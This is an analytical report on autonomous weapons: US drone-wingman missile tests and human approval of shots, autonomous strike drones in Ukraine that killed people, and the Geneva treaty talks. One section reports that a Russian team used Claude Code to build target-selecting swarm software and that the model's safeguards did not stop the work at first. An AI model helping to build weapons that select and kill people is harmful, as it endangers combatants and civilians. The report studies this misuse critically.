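The shot is good evidence that the Fury can launch a missile on command, which it had to do before anyone could test much else. Udinmwen (2026), in *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*, overstated the result by presenting it as proof that an unmanned fighter can track and strike targets. The testers had created the target, so they knew exactly where it was, and they had chosen secluded airspace with no airliner or allied jet to mistake for it.

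The Vengeance followed in November, launching an AIM-120 from its internal bay. This test also used a digital target over the Mojave, and testers ran it from the naval weapons station at China Lake. DefenseScoop reported that General Atomics declined to discuss what it had learned. The Air Force's rule on human release applies to this aircraft too, but less has been made public about who did what than for the Fury.

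Between the two firings, the Air Force tested control from a cockpit. CCAs had flown beside crewed fighters during the summer, but those fighters were not controlling them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes how an F-22 pilot took control of a single Fury in the air in early October. The pilot gave high-level tactical directives, and the software worked out how to fly the manoeuvres and carry out simulated combat tasks. Nobody fired a weapon, so the test covered the work the pilot delegates to the software but not the decision to attack, which the pilot is supposed to keep.

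A month later, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown several CCAs together for the first time, using tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. The CCAs' planned role requires them to fly as a group, which gives the person in charge much more to follow.

Two Vengeances and two Furies then flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported their departure on 3 December. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, had said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of a complete CCA engagement chain. It would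 also be the first time the drones joined older and newer crewed fighters on a mission against enemy air power. The Air Force plans to release only limited details afterwards, so outsiders may not learn how often the drones or their pilots made mistakes.

### The Australian and Turkish firings

Turkey and Australia fired missiles from similar drones before the United States did, and each country's drone reportedly hit an aerial target in late 2025. The War Zone reported that Turkey's Kizilelma shot down its target with a radar-guided missile. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, used the AIM-120, the same missile as the American drones.

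A real target is a harder test than a digital one because the missile's seeker has to find an object in the air, and the missile can miss if the data are late or slightly wrong. The Turkish and Australian firings therefore tested more of the attack than the American ones did. They are no better as evidence about combat identification, because the testers had decided in advance to treat the target drone on the cleared range as hostile. We also can't tell from a hit whether a person or the software picked the target, and the drone was acting as an autonomous weapon only if the software did.

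The MQ-28 later flew in Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise in 2026. Bartlett's unit took part, although the aircraft is not officially in the American programme.

### How an engagement would go

The Air Force's statements and the July test give a rough idea of how a CCA would attack. A sensor on an aircraft, ship or ground station detects an object, and software passes its track to the drone. Shushnar's account of the July test begins at this point. In a war, someone or something would already have labelled the object as hostile by then. That labelling, which went wrong in the Patriot and Black Hawk shootdowns, comes before the part of the chain that the testers demonstrated.

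The pilot then assigns the drone to the target. Bartlett's list of things to check at Emerald Flag included "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?" The drone's software plans and flies the approach. After the pilot approves the release, the software carries out the remaining steps, such as giving the missile the target's position and launching it within range. The missile relies on its own radar for the last part of its flight.

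General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes for the Pentagon, said that the July test confirmed CCAs could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The U.S. Air Force published his remark in the same statement as its assurance that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". The two can be consistent if, for example, a pilot decides to shoot down a particular bomber and leaves the timing of the launch to software.

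The Air Force describes CCAs as semi-autonomous. That fits if the pilot uses a display to select particular aircraft to attack, but not if the pilot sets only a type of aircraft, an area and a time limit. Letting pilots select a type might take little more than different software in the same drone and the senior reviews the directive requires.

### When the link fails

The Air Force also said in July that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". An operator cannot do that when the radio link is jammed. The statement describes CCAs as aircraft for contested environments but does not cover a lost link.

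Read literally, the rule forbids a drone that has lost its link from attacking new targets, so an enemy could stop a whole group of drones from doing so by jamming their links.

The case is harder if a pilot approves a shot at a bomber 50 miles away and the drone loses contact while still flying into range. The attack would still be semi-autonomous under the directive's definitions, because the pilot chose the target. It is less clear whether the attack would be consistent with the Air Force's promise, because the pilot made the decision but no longer has command of the drone. A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour moves ten miles in a minute. If the drone lost sight of it and had to find it again among other aircraft, the drone could attack the wrong one.

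One remedy would be to make each approval expire. A 20-second limit would give the drone little time to confuse two aircraft, but it would make the drone abandon many attacks the pilot wanted. With a five-minute limit, the drone would complete more attacks on information that nobody could correct. The Air Force would have to choose the period, and a sensible one for an empty sky might be much too long near an air route. Once the missile is in the air, losing the link to the pilot matters less to the shot because the drone sends the missile its updates, but the pilot can no longer order the drone to abandon the shot.

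A drone is less likely to lose its link when it flies with a crewed fighter. A Reaper's crew may control it by satellite from thousands of miles away, and a narrow radio beam between two nearby aircraft is harder to jam than that connection. The advantage shrinks if the pilot sends the drones far ahead to keep the fighter out of danger. Pilots who are hiding from enemy sensors will also want to transmit as little as possible.

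The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of their drones to one another. A second pilot with a working link could then take over and approve an attack that the first had begun. But someone else would have selected the target, perhaps a minute earlier, and without the evidence behind that selection, the second pilot could do little more than trust it.

### One pilot and several drones

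Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, discussed CCAs and unmanned systems more broadly at a conference on military training and simulation on 1 December 2026. He said that operators already faced a "massive cognitive load", and that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". In his view, a decision about what to shoot has to become largely intuitive for the person in the battle.

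The Air Force has not settled how many drones one pilot will direct. Trevithick cites past proposals that range from three to eight. The difference is large if a pilot must approve every shot. The share of a pilot's time that approvals take up is

ρ = n × λ × s

where n is the number of drones, λ the number of requests each one makes per minute and s the time in minutes that the pilot needs to judge a request. Suppose that each drone makes one request a minute and a careful judgement takes ten seconds. With three drones the pilot spends half of every minute on approvals. With eight, 80 seconds of work arrive every minute, and the pilot falls further behind the longer the fight lasts.

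The F-22 has one seat, so the person answering the drones' requests also has to fly the aircraft and stay alive. If flying takes half of the pilot's attention, a pilot with eight drones has less than four seconds for each request. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado misjudged a single track with about a minute to assess it.

These rates are illustrative, and real requests might be much rarer. But the requests will not be evenly spaced, because several drones that meet the same enemy formation will probably send them at the same time. If eight requests arrive together and each takes ten seconds, the pilot finishes the last one after 80 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles an hour would be nearly 27 miles closer by then. A pilot who expects this will be tempted to approve all eight immediately.

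A pilot who has too little time to check targets may have control in name only. Suppose the drones propose 100 targets, five of which are friendly aircraft. A pilot with enough time might reject four of the five, while a hurried pilot might approve everything. The mission log would record 100 human decisions in either case. If the hurried pilot's drones destroyed all five friendly aircraft, the log would also make it easy to blame the pilot, though the commander who assigned eight drones to one person would deserve more of the blame.

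Cropsey's remedy is a simpler display, which he compared to a phone that is complex inside but easy to use. The comparison has a weakness, since a mistaken tap on a phone seldom does much harm. A screen that reduces each contact to a red or blue symbol hides facts that might make a pilot hesitate, such as a missing transponder reply or a weak radar return. Designers could keep the display simple and still show the strongest evidence against each identification, which would give the pilot something to judge in the few seconds available.

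Pilots could also approve several attacks at once. Because the directive lets an operator select a whole formation, this would cut the number of requests without making the weapon autonomous. It suits a real formation better than four separate contacts. A pilot who is 98 per cent sure of each of four unrelated aircraft is only about 92 per cent sure that all of them are hostile:

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

Giving each pilot fewer drones would also work, but it would weaken the case for buying so many. The Air Force could instead let the drones fire without a pilot's approval. Cropsey did not propose this, but he said that winning means completing the OODA loop far faster than anything around it. Guetlein considered the person in the loop the weakest part of such a fast chain. If pilots cannot keep up in exercises, commanders may press to remove the approvals before they accept fewer drones.

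### Building and measuring trust

Frank Kendall, who flew in the AI-controlled X-62A when he was Air Force Secretary, said at a Mitchell Institute roundtable in July 2026, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time." Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that Kendall wanted operators to gain that experience through simulations and training exercises. Bartlett hoped that small steps such as Emerald Flag would produce "intangibles like trust in the CCA".

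The Air Force has begun to give operators this experience early. Bartlett's unit flew sorties with the Fury at Edwards in which operators led the experiments and used them to work out tactics, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Pilots who help develop the tactics should know the software's weaknesses better than pilots who receive a finished product.

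Practice can also lead people to trust a system more than its performance justifies, as the Army's training of Patriot crews did. A CCA simulator whose software always identified targets correctly would have the same effect on fighter pilots. To be useful, the simulator would have to include misidentifications, and pilots would have to learn afterwards which ones they had missed.

Published measurements of how well pilots supervise CCAs are hard to find. Officials' opinions are a poor substitute, and asking pilots how much they trust the drones would not be enough either. Suppose two pilots each review 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of which are friendly.

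| | Enemy targets approved | Friendly aircraft approved |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 98 per cent (931 of 950) | 90 per cent (45 of 50) |
| Pilot B | 95 per cent (about 902 of 950) | 20 per cent (10 of 50) |

Pilot A would probably report more trust in the drones and would destroy about 29 more enemies, while Pilot B would spare 35 more friendly aircraft. An experiment that recorded both kinds of mistake, first with three drones and then with eight, would give the Air Force a reason to choose one number of drones over the other.

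The mistakes in such an experiment would have to be rare. People who meet a false target every few minutes stay more alert than they would in a war, where one might appear after hours of correct identifications. If one proposal in 200 were wrong and the pilot reviewed one a minute, the pilot would see a mistake about every three hours and 20 minutes. Testers would need roughly 167 hours to see how pilots handled 50 mistakes. A simulator could supply those hours without using real aircraft, although the pilots would know that nobody could die.

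## Strike drones that choose targets in Ukraine

The US Air Force tested its drone wingmen over empty desert, against targets supplied by the testers. Russia and Ukraine are trying out autonomous attacks in combat, with much cheaper aircraft. In the summer of 2026, journalists reported one such attack by each side. The two attacks reportedly killed at least five people, none of them selected by an operator. The evidence is limited in places, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the war.

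### From a pilot to a lock, and from a lock to a search

Many of the small strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and steers the drone into a target by radio. A jammer disrupts the radio signal with noise. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months in a Ukrainian drone team, found FPV drones "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming", according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). The end of the flight is usually hardest because the drone is low, hills and buildings block its signal, and the jammer may be right beside the target.

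Engineers on both sides began by automating that last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps it in view and steers towards it even if the radio fails. A person has chosen the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. One company sold a guidance module for $50 to $100, and crews often needed only one or two drones for a target that had previously taken eight or nine, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The two claims are consistent. Nine piloted drones that each have a 15 per cent chance of hitting are about as likely to score at least one hit as a single drone with the module:

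1 − 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.77

The figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have a product to sell.

Target-locking software can also lose its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies had trouble with such software in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The software has kept developing, and Шподарева (2026), in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* ("AI drones find and destroy targets themselves"), reported that Ukraine's defence ministry had tested seven makers' modules for steering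 drones onto moving ground targets. Six makers passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

With automatic target selection, the pilot's role ends before anyone has chosen a target. Operators program a route to an area. Because jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone finds its way by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the terrain. There, the software searches the picture for the kinds of object it has learned to recognise, and the drone attacks one of them. In 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI-equipped systems typically did not carry out this whole process alone. A year later, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had probably fielded a drone that did, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took captured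 V2Us apart found enough computing power to run recognition software but no equipment for communicating with an operator.

Outside observers have difficulty telling how autonomous a drone is. The Lancet's maker reported hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that software had guided the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like a human pilot's.

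### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The account of the first attack comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026.

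According to this account, the Ukrainian military sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. dev.ua reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

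People chose the place and the time, and the software chose what to attack there. Its range of possible targets seems to have been very wide, since Small Wars Journal (2026) describes instructions to destroy everything the drones encountered. A user of the radar-hunting Harpy at least chooses a kind of radar. Near Bakhmut, meeting the duty to attack only military targets would have depended almost entirely on the commander's knowledge of who was in the area. That may have been enough to protect civilians if the area held only Russian positions, but it would not have protected a wounded soldier or one trying to surrender unless the software could recognise them, and Kokhanovskyy's description gives no sign that it could.

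Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako calls confirmation unlikely because Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Accounts differ on whether two people or several died. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, three years before the test was disclosed.

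Kokhanovskyy has a stake in the story because he makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. He is also building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a person only at the last step. But his account embarrasses the government whose embassy was hosting him, which makes it somewhat less likely that he made it up entirely. He also called the event a one-off test, when a bigger claim might have helped him sell drones.

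### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone's software had chosen its target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and an article by The Insider summarise the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

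The drone was a Molniya, a plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres that an operator normally flies by radio. It was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators found cameras in the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. They said its unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the software was trained to attack.

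According to the Ukrainian account, operators chose the petrol station and left the final target to the software, which looked for propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached a tank. The three people therefore died because of a flying error, not because the software mistook them for something else, so the case is little evidence of how well it recognises targets. A human pilot might have cleared the building or hit it too. If the drone had reached the tank, the explosion could have killed even more people. The operators put them in danger by choosing to attack a petrol station in a city.

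The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but it does not prove that the software selected a target, since a cruise missile flying to programmed coordinates has no operator either. The claim that the software selected a target rests on Ukrainian experts' description of the code. Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the article contains no picture of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but this does not show what they were doing.

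Other evidence makes the Ukrainian account more plausible. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported a warning made three days before the deaths by Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare. He said Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia in large numbers. Three days after the deaths, *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reported the first confirmed interception of one. These reports also come from the Ukrainian side, but Ukrainian officials were describing such drones before there were any deaths to explain.

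Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Earlier attacks by such drones may also have harmed civilians. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a news article, mentions V2U attacks on groups of people, including at markets. According to CSIS, Russia kept using and modifying the V2U despite civilian casualties. Those casualties may have been injuries rather than deaths, so Bondar may still be right that this was the first documented case of killing.

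Ukraine is carrying out similar tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths have been reported from the attacks in these tests. The tests appear to conflict with Ukraine's ban on autonomous targeting in the final stage, unless the ban exempts tests.

### Attack software written with Claude

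Anthropic found that a team in Russia was using its models to develop a fully autonomous weapon, a use it had refused to allow the Pentagon. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a small group, probably freelancers, who began in mid-May to write and test software for a swarm of explosive FPV drones using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They designed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval.

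Anthropic concluded that the team was not part of the Russian state. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The developers claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and two other state-backed bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. They ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic did not report any flight or use in combat, or any connection between the team and the Molniya. It banned the accounts.

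The developers trained their recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage, with objects sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". Software with only those two categories would have to label an ambulance driver as one or the other, or ignore the driver.

The case suggests how few people such a project now needs. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Klein was in effect praising his employer's product, but also admitting that the company's safeguards had failed to stop the work at the start. The team already had expertise and hardware, so it is unclear how much Claude sped up its work. After a ban, the developers still have any code they saved and can continue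 with another model.

### Small drones and large aircraft

A Molniya costs about $300 to $800, according to an estimate by Beskrestnov published in Odessa Journal. An Orlan reconnaissance drone costs $87,000 to $120,000, and several new unmanned fighters have engines that cost about $1 million each. Even if the onboard computer doubled the price of a Molniya, a buyer could get more than 600 of them for the price of one such engine. A mistake by a Molniya usually does less damage than one by an unmanned fighter, which could bring down an airliner, but an army can send Molniyas every day.

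The autonomous Molniya has only a camera and a computer with which to identify targets. A large aircraft has several ways to identify a target, and if they give conflicting results, it can turn away and look again or fly home. A one-way drone has to come down somewhere, so its designers must decide what it does when its battery is nearly empty and nothing in view closely matches a target. If they care mainly about hits, they will be tempted to let it attack the best match available.

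The US Air Force tested its unmanned fighters in simulation and with inert missiles before they fired a live one. In Russia, by contrast, CSIS reports that civilian engineers and volunteers develop drones such as the Molniya at the "garage" level, and the state then pays to mass-produce the ones that succeed in combat. This method quickly eliminates drones that miss, but it eliminates drones that hit the wrong people only if someone records those hits and treats them as failures.

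Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so they must review the legality of new weapons. States seldom publish these reviews, and outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers examined the software in these drones. An American version of the autonomous Molniya would need senior approval under the Pentagon's directive. Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that armed forces wrote their rules for hardware, while a software update a week after delivery can greatly extend what a drone does. A draft Russian law on AI, published for comment in March 2026, exempts defence, so it would not slow such updates.

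### Two attacks and no total

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the deaths in Zaporizhzhia without knowing how many autonomous drones Russia had launched. The known facts are consistent with very different rates. If Russia had launched only the six drones in that group, one flight in six killed bystanders. Ukraine says the tests there began in May. If Russia had flown five a day from 1 May, it would have made about 335 flights by 6 July, and the rate would be one in 335.

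The errors that become public are also unrepresentative. Three deaths in a city bring investigators and reporters, while a drone that dives into an empty field or a burnt-out truck attracts no attention. The account of the Bakhmut test has the opposite bias, because a manufacturer chose to describe a success. Ten drones went out, and the piloted drones that followed found a couple of soldiers and one truck. Several drones may have struck the same target, or some may have crashed or found nothing.

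The armies themselves may know little more. A piloted drone sends back video until it hits, so its crew usually see what they struck, but an autonomous Molniya transmits nothing and destroys itself. Unless Russia sends another aircraft to watch, its operators may have to learn the result from Ukrainian news. Mako notes that such drones may leave no operator logs or video that could help check whether an attack was lawful. Some of the best evidence so far has come from unexploded drones held by Ukraine.

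The hit rates of 70 to 80 per cent measure how often a drone strikes its intended target, not how often it selects the right one. A drone that selects its own targets could hit every one and still have chosen wrongly half the time. To measure how well it chooses, testers would have to fly it over a range with military vehicles, civilian vehicles, wrecks and dummies of people, and record every choice. This would cost little, because the drones are $800 each and testers could replace the explosive with an inert weight and recover the recordings.

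### How much jamming justifies

The military case for these drones starts with jamming. Beskrestnov expects electronic warfare to eventually cover all of Russia, as it already covers Ukraine, and to make satellite navigation impossible for long-range strikes. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he concludes that AI is "our future". An outnumbered country under invasion has good reason to keep a weapon that works when its radios fail. Matthew Rosenquist, a cybersecurity strategist, argues in Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) that responsible governments will use autonomous weapons to keep soldiers out of danger and strike military targets more precisely. He would forbid their use against civilians.

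Jamming is a strong argument for software that navigates by camera and holds a lock, but a weaker one for software that selects the target. A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in control despite jamming, as far as the cable reaches, and Beskrestnov says Russia is already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. A propane tank at a petrol station does not move, so a person could have selected one in a photograph before launch.

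The argument is strongest for moving targets beyond a cable's reach, such as supply trucks far behind the front. These are also hard to identify with one camera, because civilians drive similar trucks on the same roads.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) objects on humanitarian grounds that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees this as an accountability gap that calls for a new treaty.

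Blame is easier to assign in this case than the objection suggests, because whoever sent a drone to attack a petrol station in a city can be held responsible for that decision, regardless of which tank the software selected. It would be harder to assign for an order like the one near Bakhmut if civilians had been in the area without the commander knowing.

The objection is stronger when it concerns proof. If nobody can establish what a drone detected and selected, a commander can always claim that it was attacking a lawful target. Investigators could read the memory of the Russian computers because some of the drones did not explode and nobody had encrypted the data. They may not be able to do so again. Beskrestnov reported that the Molniya intercepted in July had a second detonation circuit, which sets off the charge if someone opens the cover. The circuit protects the design from Ukrainian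 engineers, and it would also destroy the record of what the software had chosen to attack.

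## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have met in Geneva for more than a decade to discuss a treaty on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and the newest, adopted in 2003, covers explosive remnants of war. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

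In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the following year. They decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the think tank CNAS, singles out the parties' agreement that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". The guiding principles did not specify what a person had to know or do before an attack, and the parties still had not agreed on a definition of the weapons.

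In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and revised a draft text over 30 days of formal meetings.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on others

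Many states want a treaty that would ban the autonomous weapons that are hardest to use lawfully and restrict how armed forces use the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Bonnie Docherty praised the draft for combining prohibitions and regulations in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September.

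The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) has wording for both tiers. It supports a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or has a target profile that represents people. It would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out using them against a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers.

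Supporters intend such restrictions to preserve **meaningful human control**. The phrase has no agreed definition, but supporters generally mean that a person understands what the weapon will do in the circumstances, makes a deliberate decision about the attack, and can limit or stop it. A pilot who approves attack requests from eight drones without time to read them is in the loop but has little meaningful control. A commander who sends a weapon for half an hour over a stretch of sea known to be clear of civilian ships may have more control, even without a radio link.

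*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older defensive weapons are easier to control. Their users are beside them, notice when the surroundings change and can switch them off. The weapons also respond to simple targets, such as incoming shells. An aircraft sent deep into enemy territory has no user beside it to do this, and if it uses AI to recognise vehicles, its targets may not be as simple.

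### The experts' report of September 2026

The group adopted its report on 4 September. In den Bosch had stopped the clock to finish within the mandate, and the meeting actually ended early the next morning. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

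According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood this description. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what its designers meant it for. The description covers a weapon that is given only a class of targets and picks individual targets from it. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

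The agreement on a description is progress from the previous year. In September 2025, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. But in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari finds several problems with the agreed description. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. That wording would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The agreed wording, "operating together", is looser and may include sensors and software that contribute to only some attacks. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning was the same.

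If Sari is right, states might have to review such components as parts of a weapon. The reviews would then cover headquarters software that chooses targets, but lawyers would also have to examine much equipment that has little to do with choosing targets.

In den Bosch summarised the report's requirements at a preparatory meeting for November's Review Conference, and other delegations added details. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The main measures on human control are these:

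- People must exercise control and judgment over the weapon so that its use complies with the law. Italy noted that they can do so directly or indirectly.
- People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.
- States should take measures to reduce risks at various stages of the weapon's life.
- States must carry out legal reviews, and people remain responsible and accountable for what the weapon does.

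The word "indirectly" matters most for an aircraft that may lose its link to the operator. A commander who sets its targets, area and time before take-off could presumably be exercising indirect control. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the report as requiring constant direct control, and that one of the measures still allowed autonomous functions within mission parameters a person had authorised beforehand. The report therefore does not clearly require a human in the loop.

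Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text in the last session, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions ethics or the design and development of the weapons. The draft had covered all international law, including the human rights law that governs policing, but the final version refers only to the law of armed conflict. The states also removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

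The loss of "reliability" is striking, because a commander needs to know how often a weapon attacks the wrong target. The objection was partly about legal language. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the four words as agreed terms in the law of armed conflict. He deleted another paragraph because some states would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened their existing duties.

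The ICRC's two main proposed additions were a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature and a ban on weapons that target people. The first appeared in the December 2025 draft, but the July text contained neither. After the session, France and the United States both said that states still had to settle when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. France also wanted work on how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters, how to test it and how to ensure accountability in practice.

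### Three aircraft under the proposed limits

A radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy fits the September description, because its user chooses a type of radar, its software selects which radar to attack, and the strike can kill the radar's crew. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not cover it, since its target profile is a radio signal. A military radar is also a military objective by nature. A commander could therefore use the drone over open sea or an empty desert, but seldom over a city, where its effects are hard to anticipate and limit.

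A drone wingman is harder to classify. The US Air Force promises that a person will decide on every weapon release, and if a pilot picks out each enemy aircraft, the drone does not choose the target. But the September description depends on what a system can do, so a drone whose software could choose targets by itself might count as autonomous even if no pilot ever switched that function on.

The ICRC's limits would permit much of what the Air Force plans for the drones. An enemy bomber is a military objective by nature, and its radar signature represents an aircraft rather than the people aboard. A treaty with these limits could therefore allow a drone to attack bombers without a pilot's approval, in airspace where the commander had good reason to expect no airliners. The Air Force's own promise is stricter in that case, but the treaty would be stricter about an attack on civilian trucks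 that an army had borrowed, if the software chose the trucks.

The ICRC most wants to ban small autonomous drones that attack people. The ban would cover the drones near Bakhmut, if they were in fact instructed to destroy whatever they found, and the swarm that developers in Russia designed with Claude. It would apply even over a trench with no civilians for miles. A drone whose pilot marked a soldier on the screen before the link failed would still be allowed, because a person chose the target.

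The ban would not have covered the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because its software reportedly looked for propane tanks. The limit to military objectives by nature would have covered it, because a petrol station is not military by nature, though it may become a lawful target if an army uses it.

### The vote in New York and the conference in November

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The committee sends its resolutions to the full Assembly for a final vote, which took place on 1 December the previous year (UN General Assembly,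 *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025), but neither vote is binding.

The resolution used the word "instrument", so some of the 163 may want only a voluntary text. Support for a treaty has still grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 a year later. During the Review Conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist, a legal news site, notes that this figure includes states that are only open to negotiating a treaty.

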